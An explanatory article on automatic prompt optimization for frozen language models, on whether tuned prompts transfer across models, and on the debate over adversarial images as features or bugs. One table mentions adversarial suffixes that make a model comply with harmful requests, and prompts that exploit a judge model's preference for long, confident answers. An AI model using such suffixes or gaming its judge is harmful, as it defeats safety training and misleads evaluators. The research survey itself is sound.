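# Optimizing the inputs of a frozen AI model: general improvements or exploits of that model

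## What it means to optimize the input of a frozen model

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It writes an answer by producing one token after another. Its weights, often billions of numbers set during training, determine how it computes these probabilities. Someone who cannot or does not want to change the weights can still change the prompt, the input text made up of the instructions, any worked examples and the question. Two prompts that mean nearly the same thing can score quite differently. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the explanation of the task, the ordering of the material and the formatting among the causes.

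Prompt optimization uses a program to search for good wording. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed and only its input changes. A new prompt may score higher because it describes the task better, in which case it should help other models too. It may instead suit the tendencies of one model, or exploit a flaw in that model or in the scoring rule. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

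### The objective and three ways to pursue it

Write M for the frozen model, p for the prompt, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) for n training examples, each a question with its correct answer. The optimizer looks for

p* = argmax over p of (1/n) · Σᵢ score(M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

The goal is to find the prompt that gives the model's answers the highest average score. The score can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a rating from another model. Ordinary training improves a score like this by changing the weights, which are held fixed here.

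Ramnath and colleagues point out that no one can solve this problem exactly, because the number of candidate prompts grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, and scoring each one requires running the model on every example, so all practical methods approximate the solution.

Some methods swap tokens one at a time and use gradients to choose which swaps to try. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that fill in a blank in a sentence. It added the same few "trigger" tokens to every input. For a given trigger position, the program computes the gradient, the direction in which that token's internal vector would have to move to raise the probability of the right answer fastest. Multiplying the gradient by the vector of each token in the vocabulary gives a quick but rough estimate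 of the effect of every possible swap. The program then runs the model with each of the most promising candidates (10 or 100 of them in the sentiment experiments), keeps the best one and repeats. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the search produced "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The method needs access to the model's weights to compute the gradients, but it doesn't change them.

Another family of optimizers uses a language model to write the prompts. The program starts from a seed prompt and runs the frozen model on some examples. A second model reads the results and writes a revised prompt, the program scores the revision, and the loop continues until the budget runs out. For example, in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini over at most three rounds. Depending on the system, the second model may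 read a list of earlier prompts with their scores, a written critique, or the whole record of an attempt, including error messages. The search needs only the frozen model's outputs, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The resulting prompts are usually readable instructions.

The third option is to train a prompt rewriter, a separate model whose weights do change. The rewriter reads a task description or a single question and writes a prompt. The frozen model answers, and the answer's score becomes the rewriter's reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the rewriter's weights to make prompts like those that scored well more likely, and the cycle repeats. A rewriter can also write a new prompt for each question. Training then optimizes a rule for turning questions into prompts, and p in the formula above becomes a function of x. Rewarding correct answers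 does not by itself favor readable prompts. Ramnath and colleagues describe a system called PIN, whose training objective includes a term that lowers the probability of unlikely tokens, partly to keep the prompts interpretable.

### Native gain and transferred gain

Let S(m, p) be the average score of model m with prompt p on held-out examples, meaning test items that the optimizer never used. Let p₀ be the baseline prompt, the plain one that serves as the point of comparison, and let pₛ be the prompt that an optimizer found for the source model s. The native gain is

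G(s, s) = S(s, pₛ) − S(s, p₀)

and the transferred gain, for a receiving model t that gets the same prompt unchanged, is

G(s, t) = S(t, pₛ) − S(t, p₀)

The second formula subtracts the receiving model's own baseline because a strong receiving model would otherwise make any prompt look good. For example, if a model scores 86% with the plain prompt and 84% with the transferred one, the transferred prompt has lowered its score by two points.

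In Shin and colleagues' film-review tests, RoBERTa's accuracy was 85.2% with a hand-written prompt and 91.4% with the optimized one, a native gain of 6.2 points. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%, a native gain of 19.1 points. These gains don't measure transfer, because the method customizes each prompt to one model.

To see transfer one needs a grid, with source models as rows and receiving models as columns. The numbers in this one are invented:

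| Prompt optimized on | Gain on model A | Gain on model B | Gain on model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +10 | +8 | +7 |
| Model B | +1 | +15 | −4 |
| Model C | +3 | +2 | +4 |

The native gains lie on the diagonal. B's prompt has the largest, but it adds only 1 point on A, and C does worse with it than with the plain prompt. A's prompt has a smaller native gain but keeps most of it on both other models. The grid is also asymmetric, since A's prompt adds 8 points on B, far more than B's prompt adds on A. Someone who runs model B and is deciding whether to do their own search can read down B's column and see that A's prompt already provides 8 of the 15 points that B's own prompt adds.

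There is some reason to expect rows like B's in practice. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far each deletion moved each model's answer. For the median pair of models, one model's leaning toward yes or no accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's. For the effects of the deletions the figure was about 45%. So two models can agree on the answers while depending on different sentences, which is the kind of difference that could leave a prompt working on one of them and not on the other. (Part of the 72% is just that both models know the right answer, and the gap narrows once one allows for that.)

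### Is the gain confined, and is the output better?

People often conflate these two questions. The first is whether the gain appears only on the source model or on others as well. The second is whether the output improved in the way the score was supposed to measure when the score went up. Answering the second requires a measure of quality that played no part in the optimization, such as human ratings or exact answers to held-out questions.

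All four combinations can occur. Two of the examples in the table below are published results. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tuned prompts on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and used them unchanged on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average on the held-out tests of six benchmarks rose by 9 points. *APO-DD* (2026), which studies prompts for separating interleaved conversations in a chat log, includes prompts that helped the model they were tuned on and hurt another. The two examples in the right-hand column are types of case, not findings. One involves a judge model, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The other involves an adversarial suffix, a string found by a search program that makes a model respond against its training when added to a request.

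| | Better by an independent check | No better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain carries over** | The prompts of Agrawal and colleagues, tuned on Qwen3-8B, also raise GPT-4.1 Mini's test scores | A rewriter hits on a style that the judge model overrates, whichever model writes the answers |
| **Gain confined to the source model** | Some *APO-DD* prompts raise test scores on Qwen3.5-9B and lower them on Gemma-4-12B | An adversarial suffix gets one model to comply with a harmful request and does nothing to the rest |

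A transfer test directly informs only the choice of row, because it changes the model but keeps the same scoring rule. Suppose the judge overrates long, confident answers. A prompt that asks for such answers will then raise the score of every model able to follow it, and the transfer grid will show gains even though readers are no better off. A flaw that several models share, perhaps because they learned from similar data, would have the same effect.

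Failure to transfer is also weak evidence that a prompt is a trick. The prompt may contain a reminder that corrects one model's mistake but is useless or distracting for a model that never made that mistake. Such a prompt is still a real improvement for the first model.

Some optimized prompts are hard to classify as either general improvements or exploits of one model. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) analyzes a prompt that did unusually well on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. The prompt in effect banned the conclusion "unknown". A more factually correct instruction lowered the test score, because the model often followed it incompletely, gave up early and answered "unknown". The ban improves the exact-answer score, but it is wrong as an account of how to solve such puzzles and would presumably backfire on a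 set where "unknown" was often the right answer. The benefit probably carries over to any model that tends to give up early, though that is a guess.

### Overfitting to the examples and overfitting to the model

Overfitting to the examples, in the usual statistical sense, means that the prompt does better on the examples that guided the search than on new ones from the same source, with the model unchanged. Mitra and Mahmud measured this over 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt. On average, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation items, which the optimizer had used both as feedback and to pick the winning prompt, and by 5.2 points on held-out tests. Test accuracy fell in three of the twelve runs where validation accuracy improved, but only by one item each time, which could easily be chance. As a diagnostic, they also let the optimizer see the test items, and accuracy was 95.3%,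 compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

The damage can be much larger with very few examples. *BayesPO* (2026), a gradient-guided search, tuned prompts on six examples per task. On the Membership task, the search reduced the quantity it was minimizing by more than half, but accuracy on the full test dropped from 81% to 49%. The new prompt contained an overly specific length constraint that probably fitted the six examples and little else.

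A prompt's gain can shrink on new items even if the prompt has not absorbed its examples. When a program tries many candidates on a small set and keeps the top scorer, the winning score is partly luck, which does not repeat on other items. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) selected its prompt on 24 tasks and tested it on 500 tasks on topics the optimizer had not seen. The score on the 500 rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24. The paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge, which seems plausible with only 24 tasks.

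Ordinary held-out items will miss one version of the problem. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that hold up on new items from the same source but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks, often after the prompt has grown long with narrow instructions. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) reports that revisions that improve one benchmark frequently fail on another, a pattern found with several optimizers and model families. Changing the model would not reveal this failure to transfer between tasks.

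A prompt overfits to the model when it passes the held-out test on the source model but fails on other models with the same test items. In *APO-DD*, the optimizer produced two sets of prompts for Qwen3.5-9B. One set consistently improved that model's results on test data, but on Gemma-4-12B it did worse than the seed prompt in most of the settings tried. The other set beat the seed prompt on Gemma in every setting except one, where the two were equal.

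Changing one thing at a time separates the two kinds of overfitting. The first test uses new examples with the old model, and the second uses a new model with those same new examples. The order matters because overfitting to the examples can pass for successful transfer. A prompt that contains the answers to the questions will help nearly every model, so it will raise scores across the grid. This is why the definitions of G above use held-out examples. Mitra and Mahmud guarded against this problem by forbidding their optimizer to reuse the scenario of any item it had seen. They then searched the finished prompts for eight-word sequences copied from the benchmarks, though this search would not catch a paraphrase. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had none, and the other three contained only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template.

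*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, shows how easily overfitting to a model can be confused with overfitting to a dataset. The study tuned one prompt on each of three models, then tested all three prompts unchanged on a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. They beat a prompt that a rival optimizer, TextGrad, had tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B, by 1.2 to 2.8 points on the average of eight benchmarks. The study presents this result as evidence against both kinds of overfitting. It is decent evidence against overfitting to the model, although the margin is not a transferred gain in the sense defined above, because the comparison is with a rival's prompt and not a plain baseline. The case against overfitting to the dataset is much weaker, since the eight benchmarks were the same for all four models.

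## Image classifiers: altered pictures that transfer and altered pictures that do not

An image classifier assigns a picture a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "airplane". An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but a classifier that got the original right gets the altered one wrong. Searching for one means optimizing the input of a frozen model, with pixels in place of the prompt. The score is the probability of a wrong class that the searcher chooses.

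Researchers had known since at least 2014 that a picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others, even ones with a different architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers) or different training pictures. This let attackers target models whose weights they couldn't see. In a 2019 debate in the online journal Distill, researchers used this transfer as evidence about what the alterations exploit, which might be a fault in one trained network or a pattern in the pictures that many networks learn.

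### How a program finds an adversarial image

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let L(M, x, c) be the loss of classifier M on picture x for the target class c, a number that falls as M gives c a higher probability. Starting from the original picture, the program repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · ∇ₓL(M, xₖ, c) )

The program lowers the loss by moving the pixels a small distance against the gradient ∇ₓL, where α sets the step size. If the result is farther than a fixed distance ε from the original picture, Π moves it back to that limit. Unlike tokens, pixel values vary almost continuously, so the program can follow the gradient directly, and it nearly always succeeds.

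*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which started the debate, mostly used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 color values between 0 and 1. The paper limited the total change to a photograph to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly, would shift each value by a little over two of the usual 255 brightness levels.

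### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. Take two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale f so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees on average after the worst alteration δ within the permitted distance:

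E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Suppose that a fine grain is one brightness level stronger in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. Summed over thousands of pixels, this grain could be a reliable clue, but changing each pixel by two levels would reverse it while leaving the cat's ears intact. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use the grain as readily as the ears.

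This also gives a reason to expect transfer, because the grain is in the photographs. Two classifiers trained separately on similar photographs will probably both learn it, so an alteration that reverses it for one will reverse it for the other.

### Training a classifier on wrong labels

To test whether alterations really contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier, the source model.
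2. For each training picture they picked a target class. In one version they drew it at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so that every bird became a "cat".
3. They used PGD to alter the picture until the source model put it in the target class.
4. They relabeled the picture with the target class. To a person, the result looks like a set of ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
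5. They trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

They also ran the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, which has larger photographs of nine kinds of animals. Random guessing would be correct about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the restricted ImageNet.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
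|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A classifier trained on the altered pictures did far better than guessing on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class. If they had exploited only a fault of the source model, the classifier would have learned nothing useful for ordinary photographs.

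The version with shifted labels has the lower accuracy but is the stricter test. The visible content of each training picture predicts the wrong label perfectly, so a classifier that relied on it would label birds as cats and do worse than guessing on the test pictures. The CIFAR-10 classifier gave the correct class for 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted class for only 16.2%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the shifted set with a source model they had trained to resist small alterations. A classifier trained on this set gave the correct class for 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted class for 65.5%, as one would expect if the alterations no longer contained the useful faint patterns.

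The paper then trained five architectures on the shifted-label set, which had been made with a ResNet-50 (a widely used architecture), and measured how often adversarial images made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary classifiers of each architecture. The architectures that reached higher test accuracy after training on the altered set were also the ones whose ordinary classifiers were fooled more often. This held even when an image counted as fooling a classifier only if the classifier chose the intended wrong class. Five architectures are few for a correlation, and some of it could reflect that certain architectures learn better from any data. Still, the theory predicts this correlation, since an architecture that readily learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features from altered pictures should learn them from ordinary ones too.

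### Two other explanations of the accuracy

Altering a picture toward a class might also very faintly strengthen patterns that people can recognize. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated how much of the accuracy this could explain. He took ten simple features from a linear classifier that was provably robust to small changes, and trained a linear model on only these features of the altered pictures. With random labels, the model classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

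Goh describes this as at least 23.5% out of 88%, a weak lower bound because more complex robust features might explain more. But 88% matches the original paper's result for restricted ImageNet, while its CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%. Measured against 63.3%, the leaked share would be larger than Goh's wording implies, although guessing alone would account for about 10 of the 23.5 points. With shifted labels, Goh's model scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. He therefore found no leakage there and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy in that case.

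The original team accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) and said that leakage was one reason they had made the shifted set. They give the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an alteration can move by 0.1. If the pictures are relabeled at random, the feature's average agreement with the new labels is zero. Moving the feature 0.1 toward each new label raises the agreement to 0.1, which a classifier can learn. If every cat is instead labeled a dog and every dog a cat, the agreement starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so the feature would still lead a classifier to the wrong answer on the test.

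Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, where he got a similar result without altering any pictures. He trained a classifier briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong, with those incorrect labels. A new classifier trained on them reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. Wallace concluded that the alterations are not needed, and that both experiments are an indirect form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs.

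Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiment also works when the new classifier has a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights. It must be learning features from the first model, and these would not help on ordinary photographs unless they were useful there. This argument seems to me to show that the features are useful, but Wallace's result shows that a model can learn from another model's everyday mistakes much as it does from deliberately altered pictures.

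### Alterations that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the search so that it would avoid patterns that other classifiers use. Besides the source model M, he trained ten more classifiers M₁ to M₁₀ on the same data, each from a different random start. For a picture x with true class y and target class c, his program minimizes

L(M, x, c) + average over i of L(Mᵢ, x, y)

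The first term pushes M toward the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten classifiers on the right one. He then tested the pictures on a newly trained classifier that he had not used in the search. This matters because the formula stops the pictures from fooling the original ten classifiers, but not a new one.

Nakkiran also repeated the shifted-label experiment with his pictures. The table shows his results under two different limits on the alteration. One limit caps the change to each color value, and the other caps the total Euclidean change at five times the original paper's cap.

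| Search and limit | Fools the source model | Fools a fresh classifier | New classifier gives the correct class | New classifier gives the shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD, cap per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's search, cap per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard PGD, cap on total | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's search, cap on total | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

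Nakkiran's alterations fool the source model almost as reliably as the standard ones, but they hardly ever fool a separately trained classifier. A new classifier trained on the altered pictures learns nothing from the alterations that helps on ordinary photographs. It learns to match the visible content to the shifted labels, so it does worse than guessing when scored against the correct ones. Nakkiran calls such alterations bugs because they depend on peculiarities of one trained classifier and not on any property of the data.

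In the rows for standard PGD with the cap per value, the new classifier gave the shifted class more often than the correct one. The preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found with shifted labels therefore does not hold under every kind of limit.

Nakkiran adds a toy case in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule solves it and withstands very large alterations. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fit 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The weakness came from memorizing the wrong labels, and stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

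Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist. They claimed that useful non-robust features also exist, so fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial images. They took Nakkiran's result as supporting the link between transfer and features, because a new classifier learned nothing from the alterations that did not transfer. When they added his data set to their plot of test accuracy against transfer, it fell on the trend line. The two experiments are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about which kind of alteration to emphasize.

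When a picture of a dog altered toward "airplane" also fools a fresh classifier, the transfer test shows only that the two models probably share some sensitivity. The relabeling experiment suggests that the shared pattern helps models recognize airplanes in ordinary photographs. But a person still sees a dog in the altered picture. Human judgment is the independent check here, and by that check the output got worse on both models even though the gain in score carried over. A pattern can therefore be predictive and common to many models without being something people would accept as a reason for the answer.

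### What later work changed

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both experiments on CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained on images with standard alterations reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted labels. Those trained on images with non-transferring alterations reached 11.3% and 7.8%. The 11.3% adds to Nakkiran's evidence. With random labels, the visible content of the images does not teach the classifier wrong answers, so accuracy this close to the 10% expected from guessing means that the alterations taught it almost nothing.

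Crawford and colleagues then used transfer to sort alterations. They trained four copies of the source model from different random starts and measured how much each alteration changed the copies' average output, relative to the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. They counted alterations that scored near zero as bugs. When each color value could change by only one of 255 levels, 64% of successful alterations changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of that typical difference. When it could change by up to eight levels, only 0.2% did. So bugs are common among very small alterations, and standard PGD mostly finds shared features when larger changes are allowed. The researchers caution that bugs and shared features probably lie on a continuum.

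Bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes like those used in training, about 86% of the non-transferring pictures returned to their correct class, while 95% of the standard altered pictures were still misclassified. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights that still work after a small disturbance, reduced the share of bugs at the one-level limit from 64% to 28%, but it did not increase the size of alteration needed to change the shared features. This is good evidence for the original team's view that removing bugs would leave much of the problem in place.

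Alterations may also transfer for a reason that does not require the shared pattern to be useful. Networks often represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions that stand for different concepts then overlap, so raising one partly raises others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small artificial tasks where the true class could be computed after every alteration. The transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of directions in different models became more alike. Models trained on similar data tend to develop similar overlaps, so they could share a weakness that is a side effect of compression. Stevinson and colleagues present this explanation as a complement to the one based on non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples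 Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 to argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. If they are right, transfer is weaker evidence of a useful pattern than it seemed in 2019, and the case for useful patterns depends more on the relabeling experiment.

The result of a transfer test also depends on the choice of receiving models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on labels with models trained in three other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Alterations transferred well between label-trained classifiers with different architectures, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues also trained models on pictures containing only non-robust features and compared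 their accuracy with that of models trained the same way on ordinary pictures. For the worst of the four training methods on CIFAR-10, the ratio of the two accuracies was 0.31, compared with 0.79 for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. A transfer test with only label-trained classifiers would have made these features look much more general than they are.

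In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained classifiers on altered, relabeled pictures and tested them on pictures made to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, these classifiers should have done no better than guessing. Classifiers trained with random labels scored 21% to 23% on most of the CIFAR-10 versions. Those trained with shifted labels, a stricter test, scored only 11% to 14% on the same versions, barely above guessing, but 22% to 24% on the nine-class ImageNet set. The two kinds of feature therefore seem to overlap modestly, at least on CIFAR-10.

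The usefulness of a non-robust feature also depends on the pictures. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabeling experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue images, a classifier trained only on non-robust features reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Training a classifier to rely mainly on robust features lowered its accuracy on ordinary test images from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on images degraded by noise, blur, compression and similar changes. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unmodified test photographs on which robust classifiers also do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard classifiers' errors to non-robust features.

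## Unreadable prompts that do ordinary tasks

When a program optimizes only a score, nothing makes it produce text that people can read. AutoPrompt found the prompt "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which helps RoBERTa with a harmless task on film reviews, although it looks like something an attacker would paste in. Such prompts improve the model's answers even though they are meaningless to people, unlike adversarial pictures, which keep their meaning for people but make a classifier's answers worse.

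### Choosing tokens by gradient or by reward

Shin and colleagues let their program choose the answer words as well as the prompt. RoBERTa fills in a blank after each review, and the program adds up the probabilities of a few tokens for each class. In their illustration, the tokens for a positive review include "marvelous" but also "Cris" and "philanthrop". The method also found prompts for recalling facts, which produced the right answer on the first guess 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts.

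Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, replaced the gradient with trial and error. They inserted a small trainable network into a frozen copy of distilGPT-2, a compact language model, which then writes a prompt one token at a time. They train this network like a prompt rewriter, with the task model's score as the reward, and afterwards throw it away and keep the prompt. (Some later rewriters keep the trained network and use it to write an unreadable preamble.)

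Some prompts make a model nearly certain of one class regardless of the text, and the search could exploit them if the reward were just the probability of the right class. Deng and colleagues therefore rewarded the margin between the probability of the right class and that of the most likely wrong class, with a larger weight when the answer was correct.

One RLPrompt test used AG's News, where RoBERTa-large has to label a news item as World, Sports, Business or Tech. The search had 16 examples per class. The hand-written prompt "News:" scored 76.9%. With so few examples, AutoPrompt scored only 65.7%, while RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 80.2%. One of the learned prompts, "imentariesariesaryary", reached 80%.

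So a string with no apparent meaning improved on a plain prompt by about three points, but the prompt did not need to be meaningless. Deng and colleagues listed the meaningful words that kept turning up in their learned prompts and combined some of them by hand. One combination, "Reviewer Stories", scored 81.0% on the same task. A person would probably not have guessed those two words without the search.

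A second task supports the same conclusion. GPT-2 XL had to turn negative restaurant reviews into positive ones and the reverse, and the results were scored out of 100 on a combined measure of content, style and fluency. The unreadable five-token prompts averaged 61.4. When Deng and colleagues restricted the five-token search to tokens that plausibly follow one another, it found prompts such as "I love my life (", and two pairs of these fluent prompts scored only 46 and 47. They take this as a sign that models use prompts differently from people. However, the best of their three hand-written templates, a longer, ordinary sentence asking for a more positive or more negative rewrite, did about as well as the unreadable prompts, scoring 62.3.

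The learned prompts also carried over to other models. For film reviews, the hand-written prompt "It was" followed by a blank gives RoBERTa-large 82.8%, so one can work out the transferred gains on that model from the accuracies that Deng and colleagues report for two-token prompts:

| Prompts learned on | Accuracy on RoBERTa-large | Gain over the hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (native) | 90.7% | +7.9 |
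| RoBERTa-base | 89.9% | +7.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 77.2% | −5.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 87.8% | +5.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 90.5% | +7.7 |
| GPT-2 small | 86.7% | +3.9 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82.5% | −0.3 |

(The original chart's caption and axis labels disagree about which models are the sources. These numbers follow the labels, which fit the paper's discussion.) GPT-2 predicts the next word and RoBERTa fills in blanks, yet prompts from GPT-2 medium kept nearly all of the native gain. Prompts from the two smallest models did not help.

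### Fact-retrieval prompts on fifteen models

*Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful early test of transfer. Each test item is a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. The model gets the subject and a prompt for the relation, and has to produce the object. With a hand-written prompt, the input would be "Dante was born in", followed by a blank. AutoPrompt instead searches for a separate five-token prompt for each of the 41 relations. The team used 15 models from five families and kept only facts whose answers were in every model's vocabulary, which left about 25,000.

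Across the 15 models, prompts tuned on the model itself raised average accuracy from 22.0% to 32.6%. The table shows the results when prompts tuned on one model were used on others. BERT-base and T5-large were the best source models in their classes, and the last column shows the results of a search that used both.

| Receiving model | Hand-written | Tuned on itself | Tuned on BERT-base | Tuned on T5-large | Tuned on both |
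|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 20.8 | 41.1 |
| T5-large | 28.2 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.4 | 39.6 | 32.3 | 20.3 | 36.0 |
| BART-large | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 20.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 13.1 | 19.7 |

Prompts optimized for BERT-base raise its accuracy by 15.3 points over the hand-written prompts, and they raise the accuracy of the other 14 models by an average of 4.1 points. Prompts optimized for T5-large raise its accuracy by a similar amount, 13.8 points, but lower the other models' accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. The gains on the original models were therefore not enough to tell which set of prompts was safe to reuse.

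Moving prompts between sizes of one model usually lowered scores less than moving them between types of model. For example, BERT-large scored 49.5% with its own prompts and 47.0% with BERT-base's.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also tried soft prompts, which are sequences of numerical vectors that need not match any token. Soft prompts can be fitted more freely to one model, and their average native accuracy was higher, at 43.4%. They can only be used on another model if its internal vectors have the same length, and even then accuracy on an unrelated model was below 5%. They transferred reasonably well only between a model and a smaller copy trained to imitate it. Restricting a prompt to real tokens lowers accuracy on the source model, but it seems to be part of what makes the prompt portable.

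### Choosing tokens with two models

AutoPrompt uses gradients to find candidate tokens and then tests them. These two steps can use different models. Rakotonirina and colleagues found candidates with BERT-base and chose among them with T5-large.

The resulting prompts beat the prompts tuned on BERT-base alone on nearly every model outside the BERT family. On the 13 models not used in either search, the average gain over the hand-written prompts rose from 4.1 to 6.9 points. T5-large did better with the new prompts than with prompts tuned on T5-large alone. BERT-base did worse, losing 9 of the 15 points it had gained over the hand-written prompts.

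Accuracy depends on which models one combines. With BERT-base suggesting and GPT-2 medium choosing, average accuracy over all 15 models was 27.0%, about the same as with BERT-base alone. With T5-large suggesting instead, it was 16.0%, worse than with either T5-large or GPT-2 medium alone. The researchers found that it is usually better to take suggestions from a model that does well with its own prompts, since the second model can only rank the first one's suggestions.

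They then compared the portable prompts with the rest. For the location of an organization or place, BERT-base alone gave "X contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in Y", and the pair gave "X specialisedingly based headquarters in Y". Neither is English, but the second has fewer invented words. Over all relations, the share of real English words rose from 81.7% to 86.0%. One plausible reason is that models split text into tokens differently, so another model may break an invented word into quite different pieces.

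The portable prompts also depended less on the order and position of their tokens. After random shuffling, they kept 27.9% of their accuracy, compared with 23.0% for the prompts from BERT-base alone. Deleting the last token also reduced their accuracy less.

None of these differences reliably indicates that a prompt will transfer. Prompts from the BERT-base and GPT-2 medium pair had the highest share of real words, 88.6%, but did not transfer better. Prompts from T5-large alone withstood shuffling best, keeping 36% of their accuracy, but transferred badly. The portable prompts were also less similar in meaning to the hand-written ones than BERT-base's own prompts were, which contradicted the team's first hypothesis. Rakotonirina and colleagues say they have not shown that any of these properties causes transfer.

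Some of the native gains may also come from prompts that make common answers more likely without helping the model recall anything about the subject. GPT-2 medium's prompt contained "Germany" for the country-of-origin relation and "Paris" for place of death. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, ran AutoPrompt on another model, OPT-1.3b, and found "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough Y" for the question of which continent a place belongs to. All three prompts include a possible answer. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 26.9%, more than the hand-written prompts achieve on ten of the 15 models, so a prompt could gain a good deal by favoring common answers. Such a prompt would be fitting the dataset, and its gain could carry over to other models. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from this.

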